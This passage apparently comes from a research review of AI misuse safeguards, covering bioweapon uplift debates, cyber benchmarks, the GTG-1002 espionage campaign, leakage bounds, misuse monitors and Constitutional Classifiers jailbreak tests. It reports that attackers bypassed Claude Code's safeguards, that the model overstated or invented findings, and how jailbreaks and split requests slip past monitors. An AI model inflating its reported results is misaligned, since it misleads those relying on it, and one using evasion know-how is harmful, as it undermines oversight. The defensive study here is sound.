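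Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that rely on this obstacle create a false sense of security. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also cite past efforts to document how researchers produce viruses. From these examples, they list what a person needs to succeed in a technical project, and they maintain that a model can put each element into words. They then asked three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

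The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But this is a single case, known because the man succeeded, and his work was in chemistry, which does not require keeping anything alive. The conversations with the models show that a model could describe the work to two people able to judge the description, but nobody without training then tried to follow it.

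Ho and Berg quote a 2025 argument by Norwood that a weapons project needs repeated real-world testing, and that the move from design to physical work is "a significant pinch point". Virologists also see the laboratory as an obstacle because it is expensive to equip and hard to acquire without attracting notice.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean two things. One is knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks but can be turned into test questions, such as how a virologist recognizes from an image that a culture has gone wrong. The VCT contains many such questions. Ho and Berg distinguish this from somatic tacit knowledge, which is physical skill learned through practice. High VCT scores are good evidence that models have some of the first kind, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a model can make up for a lack of physical skill.

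It is also unclear how much the second kind matters. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists consider it important but do not seem to rank it well above the other obstacles. Many people also already have laboratory access and practical training. A model that is good at finding faults in experiments might remove one of their last obstacles, whereas a complete beginner would still face most of them. So Brent and McKelvey could be right about this much smaller group even if they are wrong about beginners.

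Observing people at work in a laboratory would test this more directly, and Anthropic had already paid for longer studies of laboratory skill when it released Opus 4. Ho and Berg expected that people could still dispute the results of such studies. A trial could exaggerate the danger if it used an easy substitute task or gave participants a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. It could also understate the danger, because people who volunteer for a few weeks are unlikely to be as persistent as someone intent on killing.

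## Computer security from exercises to espionage, 2023 to 2025

Researchers who test models in computer security avoid many of these disputes. A break-in on a test system either works or fails, and the tester can wipe the system and start again without putting anyone at risk. The model can also attempt the whole task itself, so researchers don't have to recruit volunteers or guess how their persistence compares with a real attacker's.

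### Capture-the-flag exercises and Cybench

The usual test of a model's computer security skills is the capture-the-flag exercise, which comes from competitions between people. The organisers plant a weakness in a program or small server and hide a secret text, called the flag, behind it. Competitors have to exploit the weakness to read the flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions into a benchmark for models. The model works in an isolated environment, where it runs commands, receives the results and chooses its next step. A program compares the model's answer with the flag and awards one point or none, so the benchmark doesn't need judges like those in RAND's study. Unlike on a multiple-choice test, guessing doesn't help.

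The competitions also provided a human baseline, the time the first team took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Most competitors would need longer, since these are the fastest teams' times.

In 2024, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five, and the weakest model solved two. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest people more than 11 minutes. The models did better on separate steps. When the researchers broke each task into a series of questions, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of them on average, but it solved only 10% of the full tasks.

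These scores probably understate what the models could do. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 15 rounds of commands, and could look back at only the last three rounds. With three attempts and a more flexible way of typing commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task.

Scores on Cybench have since reached the maximum. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded in 89% of its attempts. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all 35 of the tasks it was given in each of ten attempts. Anthropic left out the other five tasks for technical reasons. The company no longer considers the benchmark informative about its best models.

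Some of this rise may be due to memorisation. The tasks date from 2022 to 2024, and the organisers published solutions, so newer models may have seen them in training. Zhang, Perry and colleagues note that on a similar benchmark, a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on tasks from 2022 but got no points on those from 2023, which were released after its training data ended. Capture-the-flag tasks are also simpler than real attacks, because each usually tests a single skill and the competitor knows there is a weakness to find.

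### Finding flaws in real software

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, that came closer to real work. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 scored projects. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these projects, most of them newly written so that they could not have been in the models' training data.

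The table combines results for the semifinal from DARPA (2024) with those for the final from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

(DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, so some early reports give 77% and 61%.) The results are pooled, so a flaw counts as found if any team's system found it. Better models are only one possible reason for the improvement. The teams also had another year to work on their systems, and the organisers replaced a restrictive test environment with one the teams managed themselves.

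The 18 real flaws are more striking because nobody had planted them. Six were in C programs and twelve in Java programs. The maintainers of one program had independently found and fixed one of these flaws.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task". The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, defines this as the cost of one scored success, which could be a proof that a flaw existed, a repair, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle linking such findings. A single flaw could produce many successes across the seven teams, so $152 is not the cost per flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models. The total works out to about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws. That figure includes the cost of several teams finding the same flaw, but leaves out the two years that skilled people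 spent building the systems. For comparison, DARPA notes that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

The language models' contribution to this success is harder to determine. Most teams combined them with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used models only for supporting tasks, such as writing promising inputs. It still earned 70.1 points for proving flaws, second to the 79.6 of Team Atlanta, the overall winner. Models were more central to repairing flaws, and every team used them to write the fixes.

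The final ranking is also a poor guide to the models' skill. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, but Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. Two strong rivals performed worse partway through, probably because one very large project overwhelmed their storage.

Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's security research team, Project Zero, searches real software for unknown flaws. In November 2024, Google announced that it had found one in SQLite, a widely used database engine. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports the team's belief that this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-handling error in widely used software. The claim depends on these qualifiers, because a system in DARPA's semifinal had found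 a bug in SQLite three months earlier. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw Big Sleep found was in an unreleased version, so no users were at risk.

The next SQLite case was more urgent. Google's *A summer of security* reports that Big Sleep found a critical flaw that only attackers knew about and might soon have used. Intelligence from Google's threat analysts guided the search, and the maintainers repaired the flaw in late June 2025. Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI* describes a later list of 20 flaws in open-source software, which the agent found and reproduced before human experts checked the reports.

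Big Sleep's discoveries can't be explained by a model remembering published solutions. But nobody knows how many flaws it missed, so the share it finds can't be calculated. DARPA's organisers could calculate that share for their finalists, who missed nine of the 63 planted flaws.

Both projects were meant for defence, but attackers look for the same flaws. Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. In DARPA's contest, a team could prove a flaw by making a program crash, which is much easier than taking control of a computer, moving through a network and stealing useful data.

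### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using its models for much more of this sequence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

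The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its models write and run software, and bypassed its safeguards against misuse. People chose the targets and built a system that connected the model to ordinary security tools. The model studied the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and moved between machines. It also sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

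Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

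Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, so it describes how much of the work the model did, not how hard each part was. Choosing a target or building the attack system may take little of the total effort but still be the part that most people couldn't do.

The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, and the group had to catch these errors. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its important discoveries turned out to be public information. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A capture-the-flag exercise automatically gives an invented flag a score of zero, but a spy must spend time testing each claim.

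### What outside experts doubted

Many security specialists were unconvinced. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other defenders could use to search their networks for the same intruders. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

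A columnist in SC Media wrote less than a day after the announcement that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from victims, involvement by government agencies and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and affected organisations, but its report names no victims and includes no statements from them. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

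Other critics doubted that the operation was as new or as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their view that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human input, and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old tools. Beaumont said the attackers were not "inventing something new".

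Anthropic's account partly supports his view, since it describes a group that relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools. Even so, familiar tools can greatly increase throughput when one group attacks many targets at once. The case for doubting long tasks is now weaker, because *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in April 2026. But that evaluation tested a later model and can't confirm what an earlier one did in September 2025.

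The strongest complaint is about missing evidence. Outsiders can't check the share of work done by the model, the number of intrusions or the attribution to China. Anthropic has the best view of how the group used its model, but it also sells that model to defenders, and its report recommends that security teams use AI. But the report also admits that the company's safeguards failed, which Anthropic had little reason to invent. It seems reasonable to accept that a capable group used Claude for a large part of real intrusions, and to treat the reported percentage as a rough estimate.

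Anthropic's prediction that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns has weaker support. The company described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case concerns a model's help to skilled attackers. Even that help is unmeasured, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same people would have broken into without the model.

### Leakage of work

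GTG-1002 mainly gained labour that the safeguards failed to block. The tools were public, and everyone in the group may already have known the techniques. The relevant comparison is therefore with the number of skilled people the group would otherwise have needed. Checking whether the same information was already on the internet, as RAND did, would miss most of this gain.

Cutting off a user's access to a model stops any work the model is doing for them, so detecting misuse partway through still has value, even though the user keeps any hazardous knowledge they have already learned from it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. The bans stopped further help through those accounts but could not undo the work already done, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to some networks over to other teams.

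## How leaked information is measured

Many requests in the GTG-1002 operation looked like routine security work when read one at a time. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Leakage that is spread over many harmless-looking answers needs its own measure.

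Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of leaked information in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, first released in 2024. They distinguish between two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, such as a piece of malware. An answer scores 1 if it is in the set of forbidden outputs and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure if no request can produce an answer that scores 1. Most jailbreak tests score answers this way. An inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden and doesn't care how harmless each answer looks. This adversary can succeed partly or completely, even if the model never produces a forbidden output.

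### Leakage as a change in belief

Glukhov and colleagues define leakage by how far the adversary's beliefs move. Take a forbidden question with one right answer. If the adversary gives that answer a probability of p₀ before using the model and p₁ afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

The result is in bits. One bit is how much a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

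| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 90% | 1.66 |
| 25% | 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.03 |

Confidence grows ninefold in each of the last two rows, so the logarithm is the same for both. The formula also multiplies by the final confidence, because someone who is 0.9% sure still knows almost nothing.

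Leakage in this sense is close to uplift but not the same. A passage that contains only what an adversary already believes leaks nothing, however alarming it looks, so the same passage may leak a lot to a novice and nothing to an expert. But the baseline is what the adversary believed beforehand, not what they could have found online. A fact from the first page of search results still counts as leakage if they had never looked it up.

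People can't reliably state their beliefs as probabilities, so the experiments used a small language model as the adversary. The researchers measured its confidence in each option of multiple-choice questions from WMDP, drawn from 744 that safety filters had flagged as dangerous. After at most six exchanges with a larger model protected by filters, the small model had on average become more confident in the right answers. The filters therefore leaked information, as the definition implies they can. But choosing among four options is a weak proxy for planning an attack.

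### A cap on leakage and its price

To guarantee safety against an inferential adversary, a developer would have to cap leakage in advance. Glukhov and colleagues call a safeguard an information censorship mechanism if expected leakage about a forbidden question stays below a chosen cap over any k exchanges, for every adversary in a specified group. They use an expected value because the safeguard's responses may be partly random. Only belief in forbidden answers counts as leakage, so convincing an adversary of a harmless falsehood does not breach the cap.

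Nobody could check every possible series of questions, so the paper also proves a bound based on how much a single answer can leak. If no answer leaks more than c bits, then k answers leak at most k × c bits, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. If c is 0.01 and the extra term is zero, a hundred answers could leak up to 1 bit, enough to raise someone's confidence from 25% to about 69%. Two hundred answers could leak up to 2 bits, enough to make that person certain.

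The extra term accounts for answers that reveal more together than they do separately. For example, someone could hide a yes-or-no secret by tossing a fair coin. They announce "match" if the coin shows heads and the secret is yes, or if it shows tails and the secret is no, and "no match" otherwise. Neither the announcement nor the coin result alone reveals anything about the secret, but anyone who has both can work it out. If the two were sent as separate messages, a safeguard that measured each message on its own would find zero leakage and let both through.

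Privacy researchers faced a similar problem when removing names from a data set failed to protect the people in it, because others could identify them by combining the data with other information. Differential privacy, which came later, adds a controlled amount of noise so that no one person's data affects the published results much. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety. The comparison is imperfect because a small change may make a line of code useless, whereas a slightly altered average is still useful.

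Any such cap also restricts honest users, and the paper proves an upper bound on how much they can learn from an answer. The bound is the cap c plus two other amounts. The first is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain for someone who already knew the forbidden answer. The second is the information that the answer gives in favour of permitted answers to the forbidden question. The first amount is large for a student with an unrelated question, so the bound hardly matters. It is zero for a vaccine researcher who needs the forbidden fact itself, so the researcher may learn little more than the cap allows an attacker to learn.

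This theorem formalizes the objection that honest researchers ask the same questions as attackers. How much it matters depends on how often honest work requires forbidden knowledge. This is probably more common in computer security than in most of biology, because defenders and intruders both want to know whether a flaw is exploitable.

*SNEAK* (2026) tests a related trade-off by having models write messages that should be useful without revealing too much. Several models scored near the maximum for usefulness but leaked heavily, and none consistently combined strong usefulness with low leakage. Better models might score higher on this test, but the theorem's limit would remain, since it applies to any safeguard that meets the cap.

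### How many answers a secret takes

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, start from the other end and ask how many answers an attacker needs. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property, and let I be the most information, in bits, that any one answer can reveal about it. An attacker who accepts a probability of error e then needs at least

log₂(1/e) / I

answers. For an error of 1%, log₂(100) is 6.64 bits.

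| Bits leaked per answer | Answers needed for 1% error | Answers needed for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 664 | about 997 |
| 0.1 | about 66 | about 100 |
| 1 | about 7 | about 10 |

If each answer leaks a tenth as much information, an attacker needs ten times as many answers. Reducing the attacker's error to a tenth takes only 50% more answers. A developer therefore gains much more by reducing what each answer reveals than by leaving attackers slightly less certain.

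Kaneko and Baldwin compared the formula with attacks on seven models. When the attacks adapted to earlier answers, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Hiding the reasoning is therefore a safeguard, but it also prevents honest users from using the reasoning to check an answer.

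The formula is less exact than it looks in the table, and its figure of 664 answers at 0.01 bit per answer is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a guaranteed safety margin. The paper states the formula for secrets of any size, but its derivation for a secret with a limited number of possible values requires at least 211 possible values at an error of 1%. If each answer leaks a full bit, one answer is enough to reveal a yes-or-no secret, but the formula gives seven. At 0.01 bit per answer, a majority vote over about 390 independent, equally noisy answers would get a yes-or-no secret right 99% of the time. For a secret with a million equally likely values, the paper's fuller formula gives about 1,870 answers at the same rate.

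The bound also assumes that the secret stays fixed, that the model is the attacker's only source of information and that no question can draw out more than I bits. These assumptions suit a narrow leak like the one in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), where an adversary uses a model's harmless outputs to try to infer one yes-or-no fact that the model is withholding.

A count of bits cannot fully measure what a person needs to learn a laboratory skill, such as keeping cells alive. The skill is not a single hidden fact that they could find by narrowing down a list of possible answers, and part of it is tacit knowledge.

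A working computer attack is closer to pure information, since it may consist largely of code. But an attacker can test that code on a copy of the target and learn from each failure without asking the model anything. If the model writes the program, a single answer may also leak thousands of bits. A measure of knowledge would record little or none of the work that GTG-1002 got from the model.

Nobody can therefore calculate how many answers someone would need to build a biological weapon or break into a network. The formulas are more useful for designing defences, because they separate how much each answer reveals from how many related answers one person can collect. Classifiers that block single exchanges reduce how much each answer reveals. A developer can also limit the number of answers or look for related ones.

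### Rate limits and account monitoring

Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that developers use their formula to turn rate limits into measurable safety margins. If each answer leaked 0.01 bit, collecting 664 related answers at a limit of 50 a day would take two weeks, which would give the company time to notice. But someone with 14 accounts could collect them in a day. A strict limit on all requests would also block honest programmers whose software makes hundreds of requests an hour. A limit on sensitive subjects alone would affect fewer people, but the company would first have to recognise those subjects in questions that look harmless.

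In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that judges a user's history instead of single messages. A test of safeguards needs questions that guarded models refuse, but two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP. The researchers therefore generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that a guarded model refused, that weak models got wrong, and to which several strong models without such strict safety training gave the same answer. This left fifty biology questions and some on computer security.

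One definition of "misuse uplift" is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with a strong, guarded model minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. The baseline is a freely available model rather than the internet, so the uplift shrinks as free models improve, even if the guarded model stays the same.

One monitor saves up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history and has another model judge them together. Its accuracy is measured as AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for user histories with the larger of two judging models, and from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one. Both judging models became less reliable when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic. The method also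 requires the company to link all of a person's requests to that person.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed a monitor for cases where the company can't do this. It groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough suspicious material, the monitor uses a language model to assess whether the requests, taken together, are part of an attack. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

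The researchers tested the new monitor on simulated traffic with 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of the ordinary conversations. The best monitor that read conversations separately caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. With ten ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, at a somewhat higher rate of false alarms. A large public service presumably has a far higher proportion of ordinary traffic than either simulation, so the monitor would probably perform worse there.

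The definition of "caught" is also lenient, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, even a late one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that their method helps but does not solve the problem. The method also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, since attackers tend to reuse variants of the same attempt in different accounts.

False alarms also burden honest users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and the monitor's rates for campaigns and conversations also apply to users. Among a million users, it would catch about 66 of the 100 attackers and flag about 14,700 honest people, more than 220 for each attacker caught. A company could hardly ban everyone flagged, but it could withhold an answer or look more closely at the account.

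These false alarms would probably most affect people whose work resembles an attack. The simulation's ordinary traffic came from coding agents and web chats, so the 1.47% figure may be far too low for virologists or for security testers whom companies pay to attack their own systems.

### Models that expose only the ability a user needs

Monitoring leaves the model's full ability available for every request that gets through. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose reducing that ability for each request. They borrow the computer security principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task requires. In their least-privilege language models, "privilege" means the internal computation the model can use to produce an answer.

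The proposal has three layers. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its apparent risk. An allocator uses these signals, and possibly the user's role, to choose a privilege level, g. An enforcer then restricts the model to that level. The researchers rewrite large tables of the model's parameters as sums of simpler components in a fixed order, and the enforcer uses only the first g components. Each level therefore includes everything available at the levels below it, and the company can change the level without changing the stored parameters. One copy of a model could serve a school pupil at a low level and then a virologist at a high one.

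Rauba and colleagues have tested this only on small models. As they lowered the level of a model with a billion parameters, it first failed on the hardest versions of simple puzzles while still solving the easy ones. In a model half that size, they weakened performance on chemistry questions, or on chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. At low levels, they could no longer recover information well from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model had lost ability and was not merely refusing.

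Weakening a small model's ability in chemistry is much easier than removing dangerous virology knowledge from a leading model while keeping what vaccine researchers need. Where the dangerous knowledge and the knowledge researchers need overlap, the limit that Glukhov and colleagues proved would still apply. Rauba and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees safety, and they warn that further training or persistent prompting might recover a suppressed ability.

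The allocator also has to decide how much privilege each user's request gets. One rule in the experiments raises the level when the model is uncertain, which keeps privilege low on easy requests. This rule could backfire as a safeguard, because hazardous questions are often difficult and would get the most privilege. An allocator meant for safety would have to set privilege by risk, but identical questions from a vaccine researcher and an attacker look equally risky unless the company knows who is asking, which is an argument for giving vetted users more access. Rauba and colleagues warn that the same mechanism could create discriminatory tiers of access or hidden censorship, and a user on a low tier might never find out that the model could have given a better answer.

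## Classifiers against jailbreaks, 2025 to early 2026

Rauba and colleagues tried least-privilege models only at a small scale, but classifiers that check single exchanges already protect widely used models. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its version, Constitutional Classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, focus on stopping universal jailbreaks. They reason that novices can't check scientific advice, so a model would help them through a long process only if it gave reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question they had along the way.

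### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, on which content is allowed and which is not. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. Without the permitted subjects, the classifiers would refuse too many harmless requests.

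Anthropic then uses the rules to make training examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the company translates and rewords the examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks and has a model invent new attacks. It also adds harmless requests from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate a new set of examples.

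Anthropic trains two classifiers, themselves language models, on this material. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. At each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. By then the user has already seen the beginning, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early. Anthropic therefore trains it to estimate accurately at every token, not only at the end.

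### The tests of January 2025

Anthropic built its first classifier prototype to resist jailbreaks, with little regard for convenience. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it unusable as a product.

For two months, outsiders tried to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually reports "over 3,000".

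The participants sent in 113 reports. An automatic grader compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have written, and counted the answer as a success if it scored at least half as high. No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six questions answered, even across all of their reports.

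One report that looked like a complete success resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count it against the classifiers, although a real attacker could have used the fault.

Sharma and colleagues think the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so many high-scoring answers were probably less helpful than their scores suggest. But Anthropic paid participants as soon as an answer reached half the detail, which gave them little reason to look for a better one.

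To apply the result to real projects, the researchers assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, the rate their best participant achieved, and otherwise gets partial information. If the process has ten independent steps, the attacker would get detailed answers to all of them about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The classifiers therefore look very effective against a novice, but much less so against an expert, who may need help with only two steps and would get detailed answers to both 36% of the time.

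Anthropic then made a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects, and tested it automatically on thousands of jailbreak prompts.

| | Refusal training only | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals on ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

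The 86% success rate applies only to attacks with some chance of working, because Sharma and colleagues had first discarded the prompts that failed even against a model without refusal training. In a random sample of prompts from the earlier red-teaming, about 14% succeeded against refusal training alone and 0.5% against the prototype. The classifiers cut successful attacks by a factor of about 20 in the first test and nearly 30 in the second, and refusal training contributed little in either.

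The extra refusals were about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a system of this kind for a week. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, or 11 hours per person. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons.

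Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on its own service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. The immediate feedback matters mainly for novices, since an expert can often judge an answer by reading it. Anthropic could investigate and fix weaknesses during a real attack only if it noticed the attack.

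The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal that Anthropic had set for the prototype. He thought that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps, and the nine reports that succeeded on more than six questions are a case in point. Anthropic's choice makes sense if the danger is a novice who needs help with everything, and much less sense if it is a trained person with a few specific problems. (The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a scale that grades jailbreaks by severity and likelihood, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.)

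### One harmful request in a million

As with account monitoring, even a low false-alarm rate means that a classifier blocks many more honest people than attackers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one request in a million is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it caught.

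| Per million requests | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0.99 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | about 1,000 |

For every harmful request the classifier blocks, it also blocks about a thousand harmless ones, so a blocked request has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Catching 100% of harmful requests instead of 99% would hardly change this, so improving the ratio requires blocking fewer harmless requests.

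Classifiers wrongly block some requests from honest users, mostly those whose work resembles an attacker's. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of all requests, and all those mistakes fell on the 1% of requests that concerned chemistry or biology, it would wrongly block 10% of the requests in those fields.

A company might still accept a thousand wrong refusals to stop one request, if that request could contribute to a mass killing and most of the wrongly refused ones were homework questions. But the example overstates the classifier's effectiveness because it assumes the 99% is fixed. An attacker can keep trying until a prompt gets through. If that prompt also works for other questions, the classifier may then catch almost none of that attacker's requests, even though its average across all attackers has barely changed.

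A second stage of screening reduces wrong refusals. The first classifier only passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which decides whether to refuse them. In the system Anthropic described in January 2026, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of all traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so more than 99% of the exchanges that look suspicious at first go ahead.

The disadvantage is that either stage can now miss a harmful request. If the first stage flags 99.5% of harmful requests and the second catches 99.5% of those, the system catches 99% overall. The first stage therefore has to miss very few, which is easier when its false alarms use some computing time but don't cause refusals. If one request in a million were harmful, the new system would still refuse about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one.

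### The January 2026 version

Anthropic needed a new design because the old one had begun to fail. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the old design with eight target questions and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities". These were attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the questions, with answers scoring at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and finding them took 27 hours on average. The researchers also met part of Willison's objection by counting attacks that were not universal.

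They made three changes, each addressing a problem left by the one before. The old output classifier checked only the answer, so they replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that checks the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities but required 50% more computation.

Next, they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, which then read only about a tenth of the traffic. Together with other software improvements, this cut the compute needed by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier still read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

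So they replaced it with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange appears. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for one open model, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

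A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentences, so a probe trained to predict the final verdict from the first word would learn to rate both as suspicious. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it.

If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination did better than either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

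| Design | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% a year earlier. This removes a strong commercial reason for leaving such protection out.

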